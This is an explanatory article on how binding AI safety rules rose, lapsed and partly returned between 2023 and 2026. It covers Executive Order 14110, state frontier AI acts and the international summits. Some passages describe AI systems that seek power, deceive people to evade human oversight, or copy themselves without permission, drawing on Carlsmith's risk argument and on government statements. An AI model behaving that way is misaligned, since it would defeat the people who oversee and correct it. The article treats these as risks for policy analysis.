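# Political will for binding AI safety rules, 2023 to 2026

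## What counts as a binding AI safety rule, and why its permanence matters

AI safety regulation is law and public policy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Since 2023, much of it has concerned frontier models, which are at or near the highest level of general capability for their time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Governments fear that people will use these models to attack computer networks or make biological weapons, and that developers will lose control of the models.

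A binding AI safety rule is a legal duty on an AI developer or deployer that a public authority or a court can enforce. Between 2023 and 2026 governments moved towards such rules for frontier models, then away from them, then partly back. Much of what they announced in those years was a pledge or a statement of shared concern. The difference matters when a company has a very valuable model whose safety is in doubt. A pledge lets the company decide what to do, while a binding rule may take that decision away from it if the rule is still in force.

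### From declaration to treaty

Governments have mostly worked with five kinds of instrument, which differ in whom they bind, who enforces them and who can undo them.

A declaration is a joint political statement. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They resolved to cooperate and encouraged developers to offer "context-appropriate transparency" about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration imposes no obligations on developers, nobody enforces it, and a government that changes its mind can stop acting on it without withdrawing.

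Companies make voluntary commitments themselves, often with a government as host. One example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026. In *United States*, a November 2026 survey of American frontier AI requirements, the lawyer Jonathan Tam counts it among the "voluntary, industry-led safeguards" that the Trump administration has favoured. A company that breaks such a commitment risks embarrassment, and any signatory can withdraw.

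An executive order is a US president's instruction, mainly to federal agencies. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a guide for members of Congress, explains that an order has the force of law only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. An order can therefore set agencies to work at once, but it can bind a private AI company only where one of those powers allows it. A later president can revoke an order with a signature, and Congress can nullify one that rests on delegated power. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI of 30 October 2023, lasted until 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office.

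A statute is harder to remove because a president cannot repeal one alone, as the Congressional Research Service stressed in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*. A statute can also bind companies directly. California's frontier AI act, in effect since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), those large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The state's Attorney General can sue for up to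 $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of any large developer's annual revenue.

The legislature that passed a statute can postpone it as well as repeal it. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying its duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, by 12 to 16 months, as Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* reports. A court can also strike a statute down, and in the United States federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. President Trump's order of 11 December 2025 could not preempt state laws by itself, so he used it to direct the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and to tie some federal funding to states' conduct. Eight days later, New York enacted its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which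 takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Deschamps Marquis, 2026, *New York Enacts A New AI Transparency Law*).

A treaty binds states, which must then bind companies through their own law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and Eunews (2024) listed the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU among the first to sign. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026. On 23 October 2026, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl, showed 21 signatories and no ratification other than the EU's. If four more had ratified that day, the convention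 would have taken effect in February 2027 at the earliest.

Signing alone has a small legal effect. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis, notes that under the law of treaties a signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the convention's purpose. Once in force, the convention will have a conference of its parties but no court or sanctioning authority. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, so that statute is what binds a developer in Europe. Although a treaty is the most formal of these instruments, this one binds companies less than California's act does.

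### What a rule needs in order to stop a deployment

A regulatory brake is a binding rule that can delay, restrict or stop the training, release or use of an AI system. Many binding rules are not brakes. A rule can stop a deployment whose safety is in doubt only if the rule covers the developer, something triggers it, evidence reaches the authority, someone has the power to halt the deployment, and the rule is in force at the time.

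Coverage depends on the law's criteria, such as training compute, revenue or place of business. A developer just below the threshold, or in another country, is free to go ahead. Official action might be triggered by a test result, an incident or a notice that the developer must file before release. The timing matters because a duty to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it alerts officials only after something has gone wrong.

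Evidence is perhaps the hardest condition to meet, since the company usually knows far more about its model than the regulator does. In November 2026 three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on what companies report about themselves. They asked for the means to check such claims, for instance about compute use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

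American law is weakest on the power to stop AI systems. None of the six obligations that National Law Review lists for California lets the state block a release, so a developer that publishes its plan, files its reports and tells the truth may deploy a model even if it causes wide concern. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would add evaluations before deployment and mechanisms to suspend or shut down dangerous systems, but Tam notes that they have yet to become law. The EU has stronger powers. Its AI Office supervises providers of general-purpose models under rules that Business Today's *EU's AI Act goes live* describes, and the available measures range from information requests and evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

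Many rules fail because they are not yet in force when they are needed. Illinois enacted a frontier AI act on 6 July 2026 that requires annual audits by independent third parties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start only in 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The law will therefore not require a developer to undergo an audit before releasing a dangerous model in the autumn of 2027.

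### Where regulation enters the argument for existential risk

The fear behind the strictest proposals is that humanity could permanently lose control to AI systems. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks that fear into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones hold: (1) it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65 percent); (2) there are strong incentives to build them (80 percent); (3) building such systems so that they would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40 percent); (4) some deployed systems seek power and cause very large damage, say more than $1 trillion (65 percent); (5) this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently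 disempowered (40 percent); and (6) that disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95 percent).

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, but he warned readers not to put much weight on the numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 to about 40 percent.

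An effective rule bears mainly on two of the premises, and much less on whether the technology is feasible or useful. The first premise is that unsafe systems will be easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to deploy. Carlsmith put this at only 40 percent, partly because he expected regulation, liability and other pressures to make companies less willing to deploy a system whose safety is uncertain. The second is that deployed systems will do enormous damage. He gave a 35 percent chance that they won't, partly because he expected earlier, smaller failures, which he called warning shots, to prompt a response, and partly because he expected markets, regulation and self-interest to discourage mistakes on that scale. A power to recall a system might also help keep a failure from spreading, though a system that has copied itself onto unknown computers is hard to recall.

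So Carlsmith already factored some regulation into his figures. If governments regulate less than he expected in 2021, his estimates for these two premises should go up.

A rule that may lapse lowers the probability of the premises less than a permanent rule would. Suppose, for illustration, that a good rule would halve the 65 percent probability of enormous damage. Carlsmith's total would then fall from about 5.1 to about 2.6 percent. If the rule had only an even chance of being in force when it mattered, the expected probability for that premise would be midway between 65 and 32.5 percent, and the total would fall only to about 3.9 percent, which is half the reduction.

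The real loss is probably larger. The arithmetic treats the lapse as random, but governments are most tempted to drop a rule when competition is fierce and the systems are most valuable, which is also when Carlsmith expected companies to take risks. A company that thinks a rule will be gone in three years also has little reason to spend those years building the safety tests that the rule requires. Carlsmith's horizon is 2070, about a dozen US presidential terms after the date of his report.

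A temporary rule can still buy time for research or hold back one bad release. Law is also not the only restraint, because accidents can be expensive. Carlsmith cites the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which cost the company an estimated $20 billion in direct costs. But he also thought that many developers with different appetites for risk would eventually be able to build such systems, and a rule may be the only effective restraint on the least careful of them.

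### Four signs of political will

How long a rule lasts depends on its legal form and also on political will. Transparency International's *What is political will?* reports that some writers call this "the slipperiest concept in the policy lexicon". *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) requires that enough decision-makers intend to support a particular initiative and that their support is committed. It acknowledges that commitment is difficult to establish, though its signals are observable. One definition in *What is political will?* adds a readiness to bear the costs of action over time, which matters most for a rule's survival.

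*Understanding change as politics not political will*, a paper on the British government's website, raises a fair objection to the idea of political will. It treats a failure to act as a collective action problem, in which everyone might gain if all acted but nobody wants to go first. That fits AI well, because a government may sincerely want strict rules and still hold back because its rivals have none. It is therefore safer to define political will by conduct, as the readiness of those in office to enact, keep and enforce a rule, and to look for it in attention, stated intent, enacted duties and enforcement.

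The four signs can move separately. The United States stated its intent by signing the Council of Europe convention in 2024, but it has not ratified it. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. This shows public attention, but it has not yet led to any federal duty. In the EU, duties and enforcement have moved in opposite directions. Companies and public bodies that use certain high-risk systems now do not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027, while the Commission has begun to question OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents and what they changed afterwards. Enforcement is the most telling of the four signs because a government has to give something up each time it enforces a rule.

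Political will for binding AI safety rules rose in 2023 and 2024, fell in 2025 despite resistance from some states, and partly recovered in 2026.

| Date | Event | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI | Executive order |
| 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU agree the Bletchley Declaration | Declaration |
| August 2024 | The EU's AI Act enters into force | Statute |
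| 5 September 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and the EU sign the Council of Europe convention | Treaty, not yet in force |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Executive order |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay the AI Act's high-risk duties | Proposal to amend a statute |
| December 2025 | President Trump signs an order against state AI laws; New York enacts the RAISE Act | Executive order; state statute |
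| 1 January 2026 | California's frontier AI act takes effect | State statute |
| 6 July 2026 | Illinois enacts a frontier AI act with independent audits from 2028 | State statute |
| 2 August 2026 | Further parts of the EU's AI Act begin to apply | Statute |
| September 2026 | AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary commitment |
| November 2026 | The European Commission presses OpenAI and Anthropic for details of safety incidents | Enforcement of a statute |

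## Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the order's official text, sets out eight principles that cover areas including safety, competition, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. Most of its instructions were for federal agencies, but section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies to report on their most powerful models. This requirement was probably the closest the United States came in these years to a binding federal rule on frontier AI, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

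### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 applied to companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model also counted if someone could easily modify it to perform that well. The order's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if it had safeguards against dangerous uses.

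These companies had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about any training under way or planned and how they protected it from attack. They had to disclose who owned and held a model's weights (its learned parameters) and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, because the interim wording covered tests that a company "has conducted".

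Under a separate requirement, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to bind private companies. Congress passed the act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the government could get strategically necessary goods from industry. One clause lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer the act, and this power made the reports compulsory.

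The order gave Commerce no power to stop a company from developing or releasing a model. It named the developers it covered, set a trigger for reporting and required them to give evidence to the authorities, which are most of the provisions needed to regulate a release. If a company's tests had shown that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company would have had to report the result, and officials could have asked more questions or tried persuasion. Section 4.2 did not require the company to wait for an answer before releasing the model.

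### Which models crossed the line

The order required the Commerce Department to decide which models and computing clusters were large enough to report, and it set interim thresholds until the department did so. In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed somewhat different thresholds (Federal Register, 2024).

| What the threshold covers | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
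|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | Capacity of 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 100 gigabits per second, all machines in one data centre | Capacity above 10^20 operations per second, links faster than 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |

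A common approximation shows what the main threshold means in practice:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the fragments of text from which a model learns. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model makes its prediction. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more, which gives the factor of six. A model with 500 billion parameters (5 × 10^11) and 30 trillion training tokens (3 × 10^13) therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the reporting threshold. Doubling the tokens raises the total to 1.8 × 10^26, and the developer has to report.

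About 33 trillion tokens would be enough to cross the order's reporting threshold. Two models just above and below that point would have nearly the same capabilities, so a developer could avoid the paperwork by trimming the training data slightly. Any numerical threshold has this problem. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower and would cover both models.

Whether a company must report a training run also depends on how it counts operations. Computer chips usually perform a multiplication and an addition as a single step. A company that counted each combined step once would get 9 × 10^25 for the larger run and conclude that it did not have to report it. The proposed rule prevented this by counting each combined step as two operations. It also defined training to include both the first long run and later fine-tuning.

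The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower. By the same approximation, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach it after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The order does not explain the difference, but presumably a specialised model can become dangerous at a much smaller size than a general one.

The cluster threshold is consistent with the 10^26-operation threshold for models. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would take just under twelve days to reach 10^26. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it the same job takes about a month. The government would therefore know of every site in the country that could train a reportable model within weeks, including those whose owners had not announced plans to train one.

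### A survey and an unfinished rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

The proposed rule, which the bureau published on 11 September 2024, would have turned this single exercise into permanent quarterly reporting. Companies would have notified the bureau each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions about training, security and test results. Companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to supply anything missing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could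 stop. The bureau would have kept the answers confidential.

The rule tied reports to the calendar rather than to a model's release, so even this system could have missed a fast-moving developer. A company that decided in late April to train a model in May would not have had to notify the bureau until mid-July, by which time it could have finished and released the model. Such cases would probably have been rare, because companies usually plan runs of this size much further ahead.

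Comments on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and Commerce had not made the rule final when Biden left office. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, still lists it as proposed (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024), and neither a final version nor a formal withdrawal appears to have followed. The ten months between the order and the proposal made the rule easier to abandon, because they left less time to finalize it. An agency normally has to propose and consult on the repeal of a final rule, just as it does on the rule itself, but it can abandon a draft by taking no further action.

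### Revocation in January 2025

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which cancelled 78 orders and memoranda from Biden's term. The AI order is fifty-ninth on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. In the opening paragraphs, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and climate policy but does not mention AI. The list also includes an order from Biden's first day in office that had revoked some of Trump's earlier orders on regulation.

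Three days later, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and identify any actions that might hinder that policy. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. Where that would take time, they were to grant every exemption the law allowed in the meantime. The order also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

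The administration criticized the Biden order in the plan it published in July 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the order had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", while American companies needed to be free of red tape to stay ahead. In December, in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump called it his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". His language had become much harsher in eleven months, even though the order was no longer in force.

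### The case against the order and the replies to it

The legal objection is that Biden used a wartime supply statute to regulate software. Mehra (2025) made this case in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, in January 2025, when Trump had vowed to repeal the order but it was unclear how much of it would go. Mehra reads the Defense Production Act as a means of securing critical goods for national defence, and notes that presidents have mostly used it that way, to expand mining in the 1950s, fund synthetic fuels during the 1970s energy crisis, and get ventilators and vaccines made in the pandemic. Collecting information about AI models produces no goods, and Biden had justified the order partly by harms such as fraud, discrimination and job losses, which have no direct link to national defence, and partly by dangers that had not yet appeared.

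Mehra applies the same test to Trump and finds that he also overstepped the act when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open in 2020, so the complaint is not merely partisan.

Commerce gave the main reply in its proposed rule. The act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defence, and makers of military aircraft, surveillance equipment and cyber defences already build AI into their products. The government therefore needs to know whether powerful models are available and reliable, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It also needs to know what an enemy could do with such models, so that it can prepare.

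Mehra names the same information clause as the plausible source of the reporting duty, so the dispute is mostly about purpose. Commerce's answer seems good for questions about weapons, cyberattacks and theft, and the proposed rule stayed close to those subjects. It would be a much weaker defence of the order's wider social aims. Because the order was revoked, the courts did not have to decide the question.

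Even if Commerce was right, the act could not have supported much more regulation. Its power to study an industry lets the government ask companies questions. The act's other main powers, in Mehra's account, let the president prioritise certain contracts, subsidise production, approve voluntary agreements between companies and block foreign investments. None of them would let a president hold back an American company's new model. Congress must also renew the act periodically to keep it in force. It let the act lapse in September 1990, and the act was not in effect during the Gulf War.

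Another objection is that reporting duties weigh most on smaller firms, which have no large legal departments. In reply, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It also estimated that the new reports would take about 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or about two months of one person's work, which is very little for companies that can afford such large computing clusters.

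The estimate has two weak points. It covers only the general threshold and clusters, and omits the much lower threshold for biological models, which is the one a small company or a university might reach. And as computing gets cheaper, more developers will pass a fixed threshold. Commerce expected this and said it would update the thresholds, which "may limit" the number of companies affected. That intention was reasonable, but a small developer could not have relied on it.

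The argument that mattered most politically was that the United States must win a race with China, and that any duty American companies bear and Chinese ones don't is a handicap. The Action Plan treats that race as a central concern. Arnold & Porter's summary of the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), describes plans to deny China advanced computing power through stricter export controls, and to sell American AI to allies so that they do not come to depend on Chinese technology.

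Defenders could answer that the order served the same end. The Bureau of Industry and Security presented the reports as a way of "furthering America's technological leadership" by making sure that models could withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries could not easily misuse them. A company whose weights are stolen loses its lead regardless of regulation. It would also be hard to argue that the order helped China when it told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models.

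The competition argument is weak as a complaint about the reports themselves, because a few hundred hours of form-filling a year does not slow down a company that spends billions on training. It is stronger as a prediction of further rules, and the word "foreshadowed" in the Action Plan suggests that the administration meant it that way. The order did hint at further requirements. Section 4.3 directed officials to put NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risks into guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, and then to take steps to make suitable parts of those guidelines compulsory. People who believed that mandatory reports would lead to mandatory approval therefore had some reason to object early, though the same prospect was a reason to welcome the order for those who thought frontier models might need to be held back.

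### What the revocation cancelled, changed and left in place

The reporting duty ended immediately. The proposed rule could not go ahead in its existing form because it cited the revoked order as part of its legal authority. The instructions on foreign cloud customers and on compulsory guidelines for critical infrastructure also lapsed. Guidance and anything else that agencies had already issued was not automatically withdrawn, but all of it now faced review under Executive Order 14179.

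Other products of Executive Order 14110 survived in altered form. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise memoranda M-24-10 and M-24-18, on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce had set up within NIST to test advanced models, dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and changed its name again in 2026.

The new administration also supported the testing work. According to Arnold & Porter, the Action Plan has Commerce continue working with frontier developers to understand national security risks, especially the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. These are among the dangers that Biden's order listed in its definition of a dual-use model. Paul Hastings' *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists building "an AI evaluations ecosystem" among the plan's key initiatives, alongside removing red tape. The two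 administrations therefore agreed to a surprising extent on what the government should know about these models, but disagreed about whether it could require developers to disclose it.

The legal powers behind the order also remain. Trump did not revoke the 2012 order that gives Commerce the Defense Production Act's power to collect information. Biden explained to Congress in *House Document 118-75* that the part on foreign cloud customers rested instead on a national emergency over cyberattacks, which President Obama declared in 2015. When Trump reported the revocation to Congress in a March 2025 letter, he confirmed that this emergency was still in effect. A president who wanted the reports back could therefore order a new survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the Defense Production Act in force, and the next president could cancel it just as easily.

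California's frontier AI act uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that the revoked order introduced into federal policy. Some of the order's tasks returned at the federal level in June 2026, when Trump signed his own order on advanced models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes the resemblance between the two orders, but describes the new oversight as voluntary and short of formal licensing.

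## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Executive Order 14110 applied only within US jurisdiction, but companies in China, Europe and the Middle East also develop advanced models. Governments looked for a common approach at four AI summits, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. None of the summits created a binding duty. Their declarations record what governments were willing to acknowledge jointly about catastrophic risk. By the Paris summit, fifteen months after Bletchley, they no longer jointly acknowledged any such risk.

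| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Catastrophic risk in the text | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Build a shared scientific understanding; develop risk-based national policies |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks" from weapons and from loss of human oversight | Propose risk thresholds before the Paris summit; link safety institutes in a network |
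| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, without the US and the UK | None | Launch a platform for public-interest AI; study AI's effects on energy and jobs |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries and two international bodies on one official list, including the US, the UK and China | None | Take note of voluntary platforms and guidelines |

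### Bletchley's warning

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* is mostly about frontier models. It warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they attributed part of the danger to problems of control, or systems not acting as people intend. The United States and China both accepted this wording, and no later summit text that both have endorsed is nearly as blunt.

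The commitments were modest given how serious the warning was. Governments agreed to study the risks together and build policies around them, while accepting that national approaches might differ. This meant a country could claim to be following the declaration whether it had a strict law or no law at all.

A smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, went a little further and met companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to discuss cooperation on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release. By late April 2024, Politico had reported that three of the four had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute (AISI) that access. Computer Weekly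 asked the responsible department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements just reached in Seoul "speak for themselves".

### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul summit did not have "safety" in its name, and the leaders' declaration listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals. But the ministers were more specific about danger than anyone had been at Bletchley. In their statement, which the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces, they recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which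 such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China took part in the discussions but is not among the signatories listed in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

Companies made the most concrete promises at Seoul. Sixteen of them, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024). The commitments required each company to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each company had to set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable, explain how it would check whether a model had reached them, and describe what it would do if one had. If it could not bring the risk back below a threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

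A company might, for example, set its threshold at a model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen. It would test each new model with the planned safeguards switched on. If the safeguards reliably blocked such help, it could release the model. If they failed and it could not fix them, it would have to hold the model back. This is close to how a regulation that can block a release would work, except that the company would set the threshold, run the test and judge the result itself. It could also change its approach later as long as it explained the change publicly, and no authority could enforce any of these commitments.

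Compliance was patchy from the start. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen companies just after the February deadline and found that ten had not publicly met every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. Four more companies signed later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and a December 2025 copy shows frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Six had published nothing, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covered AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original sixteen had a full framework about ten months after the deadline.

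A published framework may also commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. They acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a young industry. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, so unrealistic standards do not fully explain the low scores.

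Stelling and colleagues' findings on the promise to stop matter more than the totals. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, and often left unclear who would make the final decision. Several measured risk relative to what competitors had already released, which would let standards fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. The researchers assessed documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests. But the wording is so loose that outsiders would often struggle to tell whether a company had broken a promise.

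### Paris and the two refusals

France called its summit the AI Action Summit and organised it around five themes, which Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025) lists as public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the list of signatories, does not mention catastrophic or severe risk. The signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety but only noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risks they specifically promised to keep addressing were those to "information integrity". The statement also omits the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then.

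In *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from the earlier focus on AI safety but, as the title indicates, were disappointed by the summit as a whole.

J. D. Vance, the American vice president, went much further, telling the summit that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025). He wanted American AI to remain the world's standard, opposed excessive regulation and ideological bias in AI, and promised policies that would favour workers. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line: "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." But he added that this did not mean all concerns about safety "go out the window", according to Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking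 AI Agenda* (2025).

The United States did not sign the Paris statement and, according to the Law Gazette, declined to give its reasons. The best available evidence of them is Vance's speech, in which he warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry. The statement imposed no regulation, so Washington presumably disliked its general emphasis on international governance, sustainability and reducing inequality more than any particular clause.

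Britain refused because the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, according to a government spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated this explanation in a letter five months later. On this account, the two countries refused for nearly opposite reasons, since the Americans objected to international constraint and the British thought the text too vague. Britain renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in the same month as its refusal, which fits its stated concern with security.

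Britain's explanation is not entirely convincing. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, told the BBC it was hard to tell what in the statement the government disagreed with. A year later Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance than the earlier statement and does not mention national security.

### What almost everyone could endorse in New Delhi

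The United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China and Russia. Official counts of the endorsements differ slightly, probably because a few governments joined late. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from India's public broadcaster, gives 88 countries and international organisations at the close of the summit. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for rural development, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91.

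The declaration is about spreading the benefits of AI through cheaper access to computing power, training for workers and shared scientific tools. It comes closest to addressing safety in a short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where the governments recognise the importance of security in AI systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "catastrophic".

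Companies also made new promises, but on different subjects. Under the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, participating organisations are to gather evidence on how AI affects jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit*. This evidence would help governments, but it gives companies no reason to hold back a dangerous model.

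Each of the earlier summits had ended with a successor already planned. The New Delhi declaration promises continued cooperation without naming another summit.

### Did Paris mark a collapse?

The Paris summit could easily be called a collapse. Britain, which had founded the series, and the United States, home to most of the leading developers, both refused to sign a text that no longer mentioned the danger the series was created to address.

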